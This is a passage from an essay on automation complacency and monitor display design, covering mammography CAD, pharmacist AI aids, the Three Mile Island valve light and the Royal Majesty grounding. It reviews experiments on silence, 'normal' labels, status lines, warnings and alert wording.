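Alberdi and colleagues acknowledge that their readers may have been behaving rationally. In each 60-case set of the British trial, one or two of the unmarked cases were cancers and between six and 11 were normal. The readers had therefore learned that between one in 12 and one in four unmarked cases were cancers, a lower rate than among cases in general. In the follow-up set, one in three unmarked cases was a cancer. Relying on the absence of marks had worked reasonably well for the readers, but it stopped working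 when the software became worse without their knowledge.

This reply defends the readers, but it should not reassure anyone running a screening programme. Whether a person's sampling is rational depends on what they believe about the monitor, and these readers had no good way to update their beliefs. Only ten of them returned the questionnaire about the set. Four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the trial because fewer were distracting. In practice, software updates, new scanners and different patients can all change a monitor's miss rate, and the person at the screen may see no sign of it.

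A radiologist who spends less time on unmarked films saves that time immediately, but the patient bears most of the harm if a cancer is missed. The amount of checking that suits the radiologist may therefore be less than the screening programme would choose. For this reason, complacency is better defined by what the task requires than by what is rational for the person doing it.

Opening a reading and missing the error in it is harder to defend as efficient sampling. The students had already taken the time to open the right reading, and a moment more attention would have revealed the error. But they may have opened the readings because they had been told to, and saved their effort on the part nobody could observe. If so, requiring people to open every item will produce a complete record but may add few real checks.

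### Evidence that people check machines more

Some experiments found the opposite of complacency. In the strongest recent example, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), second readers corrected a wrong first opinion more readily when it came from an AI than from another radiologist. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the software, but the design was careful. The study randomly assigned whether each case came with AI or human marks and whether the second reader knew which.

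Second readers corrected more errors when they knew whose marks they were looking at (19.1% against 13.6%). They had also seen a summary of the AI's accuracy and common mistakes, and had practised on ten cases. All of this may have made them more sceptical than a radiologist who has used the software every day for a year.

The extra corrections came mainly from the AI's false alarms. About 72% of the lesions it marked were not cancer, so second readers were constantly reminded that it could be wrong. Each false mark also directed them to a specific place where they could see that nothing was wrong, whereas to discover a missed cancer they had to search the whole image. Readers rejected 63% of the AI's false marks on large benign calcifications, which are fairly easy to recognise, but only 21% of those on benign masses.

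The overall counts are consistent with this difference. With AI and human first readers combined, second readers corrected 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) but only 20 of 52 missed cancers (38%). However, the missed cancers may have been harder to see, and the published counts do not separate the AI's misses from the human ones. The study is good evidence that radiologists do not accept whatever an AI marks, but much weaker evidence about whether they check what it leaves unmarked.

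An older experiment in the spacecraft simulation, by Lorenz and others, is an exception. Manzey and colleagues report that people in it who had the most automated aid spent more time cross-checking than people with a less automated one. The most automated aid carried out its repair by itself unless the participant vetoed it within a fixed period, so skipping the check saved no time. In Manzey and colleagues' own first experiment, the most automated aid acted as soon as the participant confirmed, and that group took about 21 seconds per fault, against 28 for the other two aided groups. Manzey and colleagues caution that time pressure and practice also differed between the conditions in the earlier experiment. Still, the comparison suggests that people check more when skipping the check saves them no time, which would be simple for a designer to arrange.

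### Telling people to pay attention

Most of the people in these experiments had received a warning. The Berlin students heard that the aid was highly reliable but imperfect, and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. Even so, 18 of 42 accepted the wrong diagnosis. The mammogram readers had practised with the software, knew how often it placed marks and had seen examples of misplaced marks.

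None of these experiments included a group without a warning, so we cannot tell whether the warnings reduced errors. They do show that people still make many errors after a general instruction given once before work begins. The instruction may also have targeted the wrong part of the behaviour. Students opened nearly all the necessary readings, as instructed, but a large share of the errors came from readings they had opened.

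### Letting people see the system fail

Experiencing a failure has a clearer effect on checking. Bahner, Hueper and Manzey found in 2008 that people who had seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis during training checked it more thoroughly than those who had only been told it could fail. Exposure did not remove the problem, and 21% of participants in that study still followed a wrong diagnosis.

Reichenbach and colleagues tested the same idea in the experiment with 88 students. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis in the session was wrong. All the students then received either five or 20 correct diagnoses before the critical wrong one.

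| Students who accepted the wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No earlier failure** | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| **One earlier failure** | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

In the longer sessions, students who had seen the aid fail early opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, against 92.0% for the others. Their trust in the aid dropped sharply after the failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking stayed high even as their trust returned, which is encouraging for anyone who wants staff to use a monitor and still check for themselves.

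The number of correct diagnoses had no significant effect, and among students who had seen no failure, errors were less common after 20 correct diagnoses than after five. This does not fit well with the idea that complacency keeps growing as long as a system stays reliable. Complacency may develop within the first few correct diagnoses and then level off, but the experiment recorded only 11 errors, too few to detect a gradual trend.

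The benefit may be smaller outside the laboratory. The longest session lasted two hours, so the experiment does not show whether the effect would persist through a month of reliable service. The students were also tested on the same kind of failure they had already seen. A radiologist who has practised rejecting false marks may not have learned to search unmarked images, so training people to check when there is no alert should include cases where the monitor missed a problem.

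The simulation also gave quicker feedback than screening does. A wrong repair left the alarm on, so the student found out within about a minute. In screening, a cancer that both the software and the radiologist missed may be found only when the woman develops symptoms or returns for her next examination, and the radiologist who read the first one may never find out. The radiologist's everyday work therefore gives her plenty of evidence that the monitor's silence is safe and hardly any evidence against it. A department could correct some of this imbalance by collecting its monitor's confirmed misses and regularly showing them to readers, with the cancer pointed out.

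### Planted test targets

Airport security can give screeners this experience during normal work through threat image projection. Software inserts the image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, she sees a message saying that the threat was artificial. If she lets the bag through, she learns that she missed one. The airport also gets a record of how often each screener detects the planted threats.

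Giving people practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback has laboratory support. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) found that short bursts of such practice during a search reduced misses of rare targets, after several other methods had failed. Observers kept a better criterion for reporting a target when targets became rare again. They were searching without a monitor, though, so the experiment shows how to counter the effect of rarity but not whether the same practice would counter reliance on a monitor's silence.

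Planted problems have to be ones the monitor misses if they are to encourage people to search unflagged cases. If the monitor flags most of them, people will learn that its alerts are useful and its silence is safe, and they may search unflagged cases less. Planting is therefore harder than in ordinary threat projection, because someone has to find or construct realistic problems that the monitor misses and a person can detect. If the planted images have a recognisable look, people will learn to spot that look.

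The number of planted problems required is manageable. In the earlier example, 12 of the 8,958 silent cases contained a real problem, or 1 in 747. Adding one planted problem for every 200 silent cases would mean about 45 more cases to read. The person would then encounter a problem in roughly 1 silent case in 158, almost five times as often as before. Problems would still be far rarer than the targets in Wolfe and colleagues' practice bursts, so most of the benefit would probably have to come from the feedback.

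Planting test cases is also riskier in medicine than at an airport, where a false threat delays a passenger briefly at most. A fictitious mammogram must never lead to a letter to a real patient, and a reader who suspects that an odd-looking case is a test may take it less seriously even when it is real. Separate practice sessions built from old cases would avoid both dangers, but readers would know that they were being tested and might search more carefully than usual.

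## Silence compared with an explicit all-clear

Training and planted test cases are meant to change how a person responds when a monitor has found nothing. The designer also chooses whether the screen stays blank at that moment or shows a message such as "normal".

In theory, silence and an explicit all-clear should have the same effect. If a monitor gives an alert whenever a case scores above a threshold, a blank screen and the word "normal" both mean that the case scored below it. They are equally strong evidence against a problem, so a radiologist who understood the software and reasoned perfectly would search equally hard after either. But "normal" gives her an answer before she has looked, whereas a blank screen leaves her to decide whether there is a cancer. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) cites a report that automation bias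 is strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal.

### Messages on every image or only on suspicious ones

Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, compared silence with an explicit all-clear in an experiment. CAD software has usually drawn marks on the mammogram itself, which attract the eye and can cover tissue the reader needs to see. Some newer systems instead display one recommendation for the whole image, beside it. Patterson and Kunar wanted to know whether people would also rely too heavily on these messages, and whether it mattered if unsuspicious images carried one too.

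People without medical expertise took part in four experiments for course credit at the University of Warwick. Each person took part in only one.

| Experiment | Participants | Message on images flagged as suspicious | Message on all other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 39 | "Cancer Present" | None |
| **2** | 39 | "Cancer Likely" | None |
| **3** | 38 | "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" |
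| **4** | 36 | "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" |

Participants first learned what a cancer looks like from 20 images, and had to classify at least 70% of them correctly before going on. They then judged 300 mammograms, all originally normal. Patterson and Kunar had pasted a picture of a real cancer onto 30 of them, so prevalence was 10%. The messages were also simulated, with a warning on 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 normal images. Participants knew that the messages would sometimes be wrong, but not how often, and they got no feedback on their answers.

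An image without a warning had a 5.3% chance of containing a cancer (10 in 190), about half the 10% chance for images overall. A blank space or the words "Cancer Absent" was therefore weak evidence that the image was normal, and the strength of that evidence was the same in all four experiments.

Participants nevertheless missed more cancers when every image carried a message (p = 0.007). The effect was modest, explaining about 5% of the variation in miss rates left after accounting for the other factors. False alarms did not differ, so there was no measurable benefit for healthy women to offset the extra missed cancers.

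The messages seem to have changed how much evidence people wanted before reporting a cancer. On images without a warning, participants were less willing to report one when they saw an explicit all-clear than when they saw no message. Their overall ability to tell cancers from normal tissue did not differ significantly between the two displays. This looks more like automation bias, where people examine the image and then defer to the message, than complacency. But the published analysis covers errors, not search times, and someone who barely looked might also answer "absent" by default.

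Experiment 1, in which "Cancer Present" appeared only on suspicious images, had the fewest misses overall (p = 0.02 for the difference among the four experiments). Participants reported a cancer on a similar share of images in all four, between 15.5% and 16.9%. Patterson and Kunar recommend testing the Experiment 1 arrangement in a clinic.

They measured over-reliance as the gap between people's misses on cancers without a warning and their misses on cancers with one. The gap was wider when every image carried a message. It was also wider with "present" than with "likely", even though "Cancer Present" on its own gave the fewest misses. The gap grows when people either miss more of the unflagged cancers or find more of the flagged ones, so a firm warning may have widened it by helping people find more of the cancers it flagged. This measure therefore mixes the gain *g* with the loss *l* in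 the break-even condition.

Separating them would require a group working without software, and none of the four experiments had one. We therefore know that an explicit all-clear did worse than silence in these experiments, but not whether silence was harmless. It probably wasn't, because Alberdi and colleagues found a large loss on cancers that their software had merely left unmarked.

Participants in Experiment 2 also missed more of the cancers labelled "Cancer Likely" than of those with no message, which is the reverse of what over-reliance would cause. Patterson and Kunar could not explain this result, and it did not recur in Experiment 4, which used the same label and mammograms. The true advantage of silence is larger than it appears if participants in Experiment 2 happened to miss unusually many flagged cancers, and smaller if they happened to miss unusually few unflagged ones. In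 either case, this result exaggerates how much the gap widened when every image carried a message, so the difference in total misses is safer to rely on.

Patterson and Kunar did not preregister their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. They also compared separate groups of people, who may have differed in other ways. Participants saw one image at a time, without the earlier mammograms a radiologist would usually have for comparison. Patterson and Kunar expect radiologists to respond similarly because experts and non-experts search alike, but they accept that this needs testing.

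If the finding carries over, it affects who should read the unflagged cases. Goldenberg and Peled suggested in 2011 that less experienced staff could handle cases with a negative software result while experienced readers verified the positive ones. Patterson and Kunar advise against this in cancer screening. Less experienced readers may depend more on the software, and this arrangement would give them the unflagged cases, which include any cancers it missed.

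### Radiologists and false "Normal" labels

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six practising radiologists with between one and 14 years of experience read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart. They decided for each X-ray whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half the X-rays showed lung cancer.

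The radiologists had no AI in the first session. In the other three, the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in the corner of every image, and the experimenter read it aloud. The radiologists believed they were evaluating several real AI programs, but the researchers had chosen the labels themselves. The researchers labelled four of the cancers "Normal" and eight of the cancer-free X-rays "Abnormal", and labelled the other 78 correctly. One radiologist suspected the real purpose, so the analysis covers the other five.

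In one of the three sessions with AI, the experimenter told the radiologists that the AI's results would be deleted, and in the other two that they would be kept. In the last session, a box also outlined the suspicious area on each image labelled "Abnormal".

| Session | Misses on the 4 cancers labelled "Normal" | False alarms on the 8 cancer-free X-rays labelled "Abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 2.7% | 51.4% |
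| **AI results kept** | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| **AI results deleted** | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| **AI results kept, with boxes** | 20.7% | 80.5% |

All three increases in misses were statistically significant, but their size is uncertain because five radiologists reading four cancers make only 20 readings per session. A miss rate of 33% amounts to six or seven of those readings, and its 95% confidence interval is 21.5% to 46.9%.

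Bernstein and colleagues deliberately put false labels on cases that radiologists were likely to get right alone. They think this made the readers harder to mislead, and that the effect in clinics is probably larger. But this choice also meant that the labels could overturn more correct decisions than they could have on cancers that radiologists often miss anyway.

The radiologists had good reason to take the labels seriously. Of the 41 X-rays labelled "Normal", 37 were cancer-free, so the label lowered the chance of cancer from 50% to about 10%. When the label was right, they made more correct decisions with AI than without it. But they had found nearly all of the four mislabelled cancers when working alone, so relying on the label for these images mostly made their decisions worse.

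Every image in the AI sessions carried a label, so we cannot tell from this study whether "Normal" did more harm than no label would have. Misses rose by 18 to 30 percentage points. That range includes the 25-point loss that Alberdi and colleagues found on unmarked mammograms, but the two studies used different images and readers.

In the session with boxes, the radiologists missed 20.7% of the cancers falsely labelled "Normal", down from 33.0% (p = 0.04), although those images had no box on them. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved the radiologists effort on other images and left them more attention for these. However, the session with boxes always came last, after the radiologists had worked through two sets of partly wrong labels. They might have become more sceptical by then, so the order could account for some of the improvement.

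Deleting the AI's results reduced false alarms slightly, from 86.0% to 80.5% (p = 0.03). The fall in misses, from 33.0% to 26.7%, was not significant. Bernstein and colleagues' explanation is that radiologists worry about being blamed if they overrule a recorded AI result that turns out to be right. That worry is probably stronger when they dismiss an "Abnormal" label than when they order a scan despite a "Normal" one, which would fit the results. It may not justify deleting results in practice, since a hospital needs them to find out how often its monitor misses problems. Keeping them in a log outside the patient's file might reduce the pressure to agree with the AI, but the experiment did not test this.

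### The relief-valve light at Three Mile Island

The false labels in these experiments were mistaken judgements about an image. An all-clear can also mislead because people misunderstand what it measures.

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to reduce the pressure in the reactor's cooling system. It should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped through it. A light in the control room showed only that the control system had sent the valve a signal to close. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the operators relied on this light, believed the valve had closed and did not heed other signs that it was open. The leak continued for more than two hours.

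The light was installed because a relief valve had stuck open at the same reactor a year earlier. It worked as designed, but it indicated only that the valve had received the signal to close. In normal operation the valve then closed, so nobody could have noticed that the light didn't show the valve's actual position. The operators needed the light when the valve failed, but it could not show them that the valve had received the signal and stayed open.

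The operators also cut the emergency water supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, because they feared that the cooling system was filling up completely. The Commission concluded that without this cut the reactor core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open. Evidence that the light was misleading was hard to find in the control room, because more than 100 alarms went off in the early stages and the printer that recorded them ran over an hour and a half behind.

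Software can easily create the same confusion. A hospital system could show a green tick once it has sent a scan for analysis, even if the analysis program crashed before opening the file. Staff would take the tick to mean that the patient was clear, when it only confirmed that the scan had been sent.

### When silence means that the monitor has failed

The evidence so far favours silence over an explicit all-clear, but silence has a serious weakness. A screen stays blank when the monitor has found nothing, and it may also stay blank when the monitor has crashed, lost its connection or never received the case. With an explicit all-clear, someone used to seeing "normal" on every clear image would at least notice if the labels stopped appearing.

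A cruise ship ran aground in 1995 after a failure of this kind. The *Royal Majesty* was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard when it hit a shoal near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* estimates the damage and lost revenue at about $7 million. (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, investigates transport accidents in the United States.)

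About an hour after the ship left port, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading without accounting for wind or current, which slowly pushed the ship westwards. It signalled the change with a one-second alarm and two small abbreviations on its screen, in the chart room behind the bridge. The installer had not connected the receiver to a louder external alarm. The display at the main console looked the same as before.

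The autopilot had an alarm for unreliable position data. It compared the GPS receiver's position with its own dead-reckoning estimate and sounded if the two were more than 200 metres apart. Once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, based on the same speed and compass readings, the positions matched almost perfectly and the alarm stayed silent. It had usually sounded during earlier GPS problems, so the officers probably took its silence to mean that the position was correct. They sailed on for more than 34 hours. On the last evening the second officer failed to find a buoy he was expecting but told the captain he had seen it, partly because the GPS showed the ship on track.

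The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* to the shipping industry describes a single-point, "silent" failure. It attributes the accident to the officers' overreliance on the automated system, and to inadequate training, poor design and the second officer's failure to act on several signs that the ship was off course.

An explicit all-clear would not have helped. The console already had something close to one, a map that showed the ship on its planned route. A green "position OK" light controlled by the same comparison would also have stayed green. The officers needed to see clearly, from where they sat, that the position was now an estimate and that the last satellite fix was hours old. The NTSB recommended that bridge systems compare independent receivers and actively notify the crew when position data fail or disagree. It also wanted critical alarms to keep sounding until someone silences them.

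### A status display without a verdict

A designer can address this weakness without bringing back a "normal" message. The screen can show that the monitor is running, what it examined and when, and what it cannot detect, while giving no opinion on the case. An invented example for a mammogram is "Analysed 09:42. 4 of 4 images read. Checks for masses and calcifications only." The same line would appear on flagged and unflagged examinations, so it would give no reason to think a particular woman is healthy.

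| What has happened | Silence only | "Normal" labels | Status line |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The monitor ran and there is no cancer** | Blank | "Normal" | "4 of 4 images read" |
| **The monitor ran and missed a cancer** | Blank | "Normal" | "4 of 4 images read" |
| **The monitor could not read one image** | Blank | Possibly "Normal" | "3 of 4 images read" |
| **The monitor was not working** | Blank | No label | "Not analysed" |
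| **The problem is of a kind it does not check for** | Blank | "Normal" | "Checks for masses and calcifications only" |

A status line would help with the last three rows. It would not reveal an ordinary miss, because the monitor cannot detect its own misses. The reader can still infer that an analysed image with no alert scored below the threshold. The hope is that she will give this inference less weight than the word "normal", as participants did in Patterson and Kunar's experiments.

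The status line has to be more trustworthy than the light at Three Mile Island, so software should write "4 of 4 images read" only after the analysis has returned a result for each image, not when it has merely sent them. The check on the monitor also needs its own source of information, which the alarm on the *Royal Majesty* lacked. One option is to run a stored mammogram with a known cancer through the whole system every morning and confirm that an alert appears on the radiologist's screen. This would catch a crash or a broken connection, but not a gradual fall in accuracy on other kinds of cancer.

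If the monitor stops working, people also need an alert about the monitor itself, not just a change to a few words in a line they see hundreds of times a day. The abbreviations on the ship's GPS screen were correct for the whole voyage, but none of the officers noticed them until after the grounding.

Challen and colleagues add that software should decline to make a prediction when its confidence is low or its information is inadequate. They warn that a system may predict a low risk of disease when relevant data are missing, leaving the clinician unable to tell how untrustworthy the prediction is. But they also note that machine-learning systems can be poor at detecting a relevant change in their data and may keep making confident errors. One eye-disease system worked well on scans from one machine but not on those from another until its developers added a step to adjust for the difference.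 A rule that blocks analysis of images from any scanner the hospital has not tested would be safer than relying on the software's confidence.

None of this settles whether a person should look at the unflagged cases. An organisation that buys a monitor to save time may want people to check less, and it can use the re-checking condition given earlier to decide when that is justified. If nobody needs to look, the organisation can say so openly and take responsibility for the cases the monitor misses. If it instead requires a radiologist to read the image while showing her the word "normal", it makes her answerable for a check that the display discourages.

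### Saying what the monitor does not check

A monitor that works perfectly can still stay silent about a problem it wasn't set up to detect. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested this with 64 written radiology cases. Each described a lung nodule and an unrelated dangerous finding, such as a tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air collapses a lung and puts pressure on the heart.

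When Shin asked four language models to report all significant findings, they mentioned the dangerous one almost every time. When he asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, they mentioned the dangerous finding between 8% and 53% of the time, depending on the model. When he told them to report only the nodule, none mentioned the dangerous finding. The two OpenAI models completed about nine in ten of the nodule work-ups but left out the dangerous finding in about eight in ten. A doctor reading such a report would see a competent answer with no sign that anything was missing.

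Shin also tested three larger models in June 2026, using 24 of the cases, and not all of them behaved like this. OpenAI's GPT-5 left out the dangerous finding in every usable response to the narrower instructions, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in at least 91%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83% to 96%. If a hospital replaced one model with another, silence could therefore mean something different even though the screen looked the same.

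The study is a preprint by a single author. Its cases were short texts built from templates, and other AI models judged whether each response mentioned the finding. In a related test with artificial shapes pasted onto chest pictures, the models again reported the shapes much less often when they had another task. Shin did not study how human readers respond to the omissions.

Still, the results are a good reason to avoid the word "normal" for a monitor with a narrow task. "No nodules found" would be accurate, but it is still a verdict. A status line such as "Checks for lung nodules only" can give the scope without a verdict. A list of everything the monitor cannot detect would be endless, so it is more practical to name what it checks for and any important exclusion that staff might not expect.

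The instruction alone is an unreliable guide to a general-purpose model's scope, because models differ so much in what they add unprompted. Shin proposes that developers measure this by running the same cases once with the narrow instruction and once with an open one, then counting the dangerous findings that appear only under the open instruction.

Another solution is to widen the search. Shin gave a second model the narrow reports from the first, along with the original case, and asked it to flag any critical finding the report had left out. The second model found all 24 omissions. It also raised three false alerts on 24 similar cases with no dangerous finding. At that rate, it would add about 1,240 false alerts to the 10,000-case example, where the monitor already gives 1,042 alerts. This estimate is rough because it comes from only three alerts, but a second check like this could easily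 take more of a person's time than the first.

### Testing the status display

None of these studies tested a status display on the people who would use it. Patterson and Kunar compared silence with a verdict, Bernstein and colleagues showed a verdict on every image, and Shin tested only models. The argument for displaying scope and working status rests on two accidents and on experiments with other displays, so the design is reasonable to try but not yet proven.

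Readers might treat a status line such as "4 of 4 images read" as another way of saying "normal" and search no harder than they do with an explicit all-clear. They might also stop noticing the line after a few days. If the line states the software's scope, such as "checks for masses and calcifications only", a radiologist may look more carefully for other abnormalities but assume that the software has dealt with those two.

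A useful trial would assign readers at random to a blank screen, "normal" labels, a status line or no software. It would include cancers that the monitor misses, a few cases with an unread image, and a period when the monitor is not working. The main result would be the share of the missed cancers that readers find, but the trial should also record how long readers take to notice the outage.

Such a trial would need to be fairly large. If readers found 50% of the missed cancers with one display and 40% with another, the trial would need about 385 readings of such cancers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each reader saw ten of these cancers, each group would need at least 39 readers, and probably more, because readings by the same person tend to be similar.

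## How to word an alert

An alert that consists only of the word "Abnormal" leaves out most of what the person needs. A fuller alert includes what the monitor detected, how certain the finding is, what to check, and how she can respond.

An alert should state what the monitor detected, such as a long metal object in a suitcase, separately from the conclusion that the object is a weapon, because the observation can be right when the conclusion is wrong. The most useful measure of certainty is how often similar alerts point to a real problem. The alert should also suggest a check that the reader can do straight away and that could change their mind. The response options affect how easily the reader can disagree. If the only buttons are "Confirm" and "Dismiss", someone who is unsure has to pretend to be sure.

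### One finding worded three ways

In an invented example, software has marked part of a mammogram where lines of tissue seem to converge, which can be a sign of cancer, and about 1 in 20 such marks turns out to be cancer.

| | Wording | What the reader is likely to do |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdict** | "Cancer suspected in the left breast." | Agree or disagree with the software's conclusion |
| **Probability** | "Left breast: about 1 in 20 marks like this is cancer." | Decide how much time the mark deserves |
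| **Request to check** | "Left breast, upper outer part: tissue lines seem to converge. Were they there in 2024?" | Open the earlier images and compare them |

The verdict is quick to read, but it gives a radiologist who doubts it nothing to test. The probability shows how uncertain the finding is, but it doesn't tell her what to look for, and she may dismiss the mark quickly because 19 in 20 such marks are harmless. The request gives her a question she can answer from the images, but she may answer it and overlook something else nearby.

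A request also works only if the monitor can identify what it detected. Many systems output only a score and a location. If a designer added a sentence about converging lines to that output, the sentence would be a guess presented as an observation.

An alert can include both the probability and the request: "Left breast, upper outer part: tissue lines seem to converge. About 1 in 20 marks like this is cancer. Compare with 2024." The buttons could be "New or changed", "Unchanged", "I can't see it" and "Unsure, ask a second reader". They record what the reader saw, which is more useful to the hospital than whether she agreed with the software. Researchers have tested some of these features separately, with mixed results.

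### Warning people that the software makes mistakes

The easiest way to express uncertainty is a general notice that the software can be wrong. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, tested such notices in three experiments, each with 40 people who had no medical training. Participants searched mammograms for pictures of real masses that the researchers had pasted in. Red boxes marked areas the software had supposedly flagged. When there was a mass, the box was in the right place 60% of the time, in the wrong place 20% of the time and missing 20% of the time. A quarter of the images without a mass also had a box.

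In the first experiment, half the participants read that the boxes greatly help people find cancers, and the other half read that the boxes were "likely to cause you to miss a cancer if it is incorrectly used". This mild warning made no measurable difference to misses or false alarms.

The next warning was much stronger. Participants read that people who rely on the boxes can fail to search properly and that the boxes were often incorrect. The warning ended with "Please IGNORE the CAD cues and DO NOT use them". The comparison group read that the boxes were accurate and should be used.

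| Experiment | Images with a target | Warning | Effect on misses | Effect on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 50% | Mild | None found | None found |
| **2** | 50% | Strong | Fewer when the box was in the wrong place | Fewer when a box marked healthy tissue |
| **3** | 10% | Strong | None found | Fewer when a box marked healthy tissue |

The evidence that the strong warning reduced misses in the second experiment is weak (p = 0.04), and the reduction applied only to cancers on images with a box somewhere else. The warning may have helped people look beyond a misleading box, but when an image had no box, participants who had read the warning did not miss significantly fewer cancers than the others.

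Kunar and Watson explain the third experiment with the low-prevalence effect. People searching for rare targets give up sooner and demand more evidence before reporting one, and a warning about the boxes doesn't change either habit. The warned group was less willing overall to report a cancer, which helps avoid false alarms but doesn't help find more cancers.

A general disclaimer can make people more sceptical of the alerts they see, but it doesn't help them find a problem that never triggered one. At 50% prevalence, 60 of the 105 boxes marked a cancer. At 10%, only 60 of 305 did, so someone who had learned to distrust boxes had many more false ones to reject, and each box showed her where to look. The 20 cancers without a box were among 695 unmarked images, and the warning didn't indicate which ones to check.

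The experiments had no neutral group, so the encouragement given to the comparison group may account for some of the difference. In the second experiment, participants spent less than two seconds per image on average, far less than a radiologist would. The strong warning also combined information about errors with an order to ignore the software, and a hospital that had paid for the software could hardly give its staff that order. A line such as "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a screen is much closer to the mild warning, which had no effect.

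Even people under orders to ignore the boxes couldn't do so completely. They still made more errors when a box was wrong.

### Showing how sure the software is

Unlike a general warning, a display of uncertainty can change from case to case. Lester, Rowell and colleagues tested such a display in a randomised trial with 30 pharmacists (*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, 2025). Each pharmacist compared a photograph of the pills in a bottle with a reference photograph of the prescribed drug, then accepted or rejected the bottle. They checked 100 bottles with AI help and 100 without.

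Fifteen pharmacists saw green ticks showing whether the pills matched in imprint, colour, shape and scoring (the groove for splitting a tablet). The other 15 saw the ticks and a histogram of the software's predicted probabilities. The software made 50 slightly different predictions for each photograph, so a wide spread in the histogram meant the prediction was uncertain.

| Share of correct decisions | Bottles per pharmacist with AI | No AI | Ticks only | Ticks and histogram |
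|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Right drug, AI advised accepting** | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| **Right drug, AI advised rejecting** | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| **Wrong drug, AI advised rejecting** | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| **Wrong drug, AI advised accepting** | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| **All bottles** | 100 | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

Lester and colleagues conclude that the histogram protected pharmacists from bad advice to accept the wrong drug. Accepting the wrong drug is the error that matters most for patients, but the evidence for this protection is very thin. Each pharmacist saw only two bottles with such advice, and the group made 25 correct decisions out of 30 with the histogram and 23 out of 30 without it.

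There is better evidence that the histogram helped pharmacists to reject the wrong drug when the software had also spotted it. However, it also made them reject more bottles that contained the right drug. Suppose 100 of 10,000 bottles contained the wrong drug and the software's advice was always right. At the trial's rates, pharmacists with the histogram would reject about four more of the wrong bottles than those without it, and about 500 more of the right ones. That could be worthwhile if a second check takes a few seconds and the wrong drug could kill someone, but the extra work would be noticeable in a busy pharmacy.

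Lester and colleagues suggest that the histogram introduced doubt, which made pharmacists more cautious. Caution can't be the whole explanation, because when the software wrongly advised rejecting a bottle, the group with the histogram was less likely to reject it. The spread of the bars may have shown these pharmacists when the advice was unreliable. They were also 0.3 to 1.9 seconds faster than the group with ticks alone in all four situations, but they were about seven years younger on average, which might explain some of the difference.

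### When a definite message does better

Hedging an alert does not always improve it. The pharmacists who saw definite ticks made slightly more correct decisions overall. In Patterson and Kunar's mammogram experiments, too, showing "Cancer Present" only on suspicious images led to fewer misses than displays that used "Cancer Likely".

One reason is that a definite message helps most when the monitor is right, and in the pharmacist trial the monitor was right for 82 of the 100 bottles. The histogram did better on the 18 bottles with bad advice, but these were too few to change the overall result. If the software had made more errors, the histogram might have done better overall.

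It also matters whether the stated uncertainty varies between cases. "Likely" appeared on every flagged mammogram, so it could not help anyone tell a correct warning from a false one. The histogram might have helped with this. "Likely" was also inaccurate, since only 20 of the 110 warnings in those experiments pointed to a cancer.

Finally, a pharmacist can settle doubts by reading the imprint on the pill, but a student looking for cancer in a mammogram has no comparable check and may just become less willing to report anything. None of these experiments tested the explanations directly, but the results suggest that uncertainty is most useful when it is specific to the case and comes with something to check.

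### Graded alarms

A *graded alarm*, also called a likelihood alarm, uses a few levels of urgency instead of a full probability. Splitting the 1,042 alerts from the earlier 10,000-case example at the high threshold shows how these levels can help.

| Level | Alerts | Real problems | Share that are real | Time to check at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong** | 334 | 36 | 1 in 9 | 11 hours |
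| **Weak** | 708 | 12 | 1 in 59 | 24 hours |

Someone who starts with the strong alerts finds most of the problems in the first 11 hours, a third of her time. If the alerts were ungraded and in random order, she would find only about 15 real problems in those hours, even if she recognised every one she came to. Grading does not reduce the number of problems the monitor misses, and it creates a risk that she will treat "weak" as an all-clear.

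Adding more alert levels does not always help. Of the 1,000 alerts that the low threshold would add, 0.6% are real, the same as the prevalence among all 10,000 cases. A "very weak" alert would therefore mark cases no riskier than average.

Readers also need to know what the levels mean. Schuler studied a related question, whether it helps to tell people in advance how reliable an automated aid's alarms are. Participants searched images for threats with the aid's help while also doing a tracking task. Those who received the reliability figures adjusted their behaviour slightly faster than those who did not. The advantage may have been small because both groups could learn from feedback after each trial. Advance figures could matter more in screening, where feedback is slow or absent, but the experiment did not test that.

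### Phrasing the output as a question

In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry et al., 2023), 204 participants judged whether socially divisive statements were logically valid. They recognised flawed reasoning more often when an AI system turned its explanation into a question than when it explained the flaw or gave no feedback.

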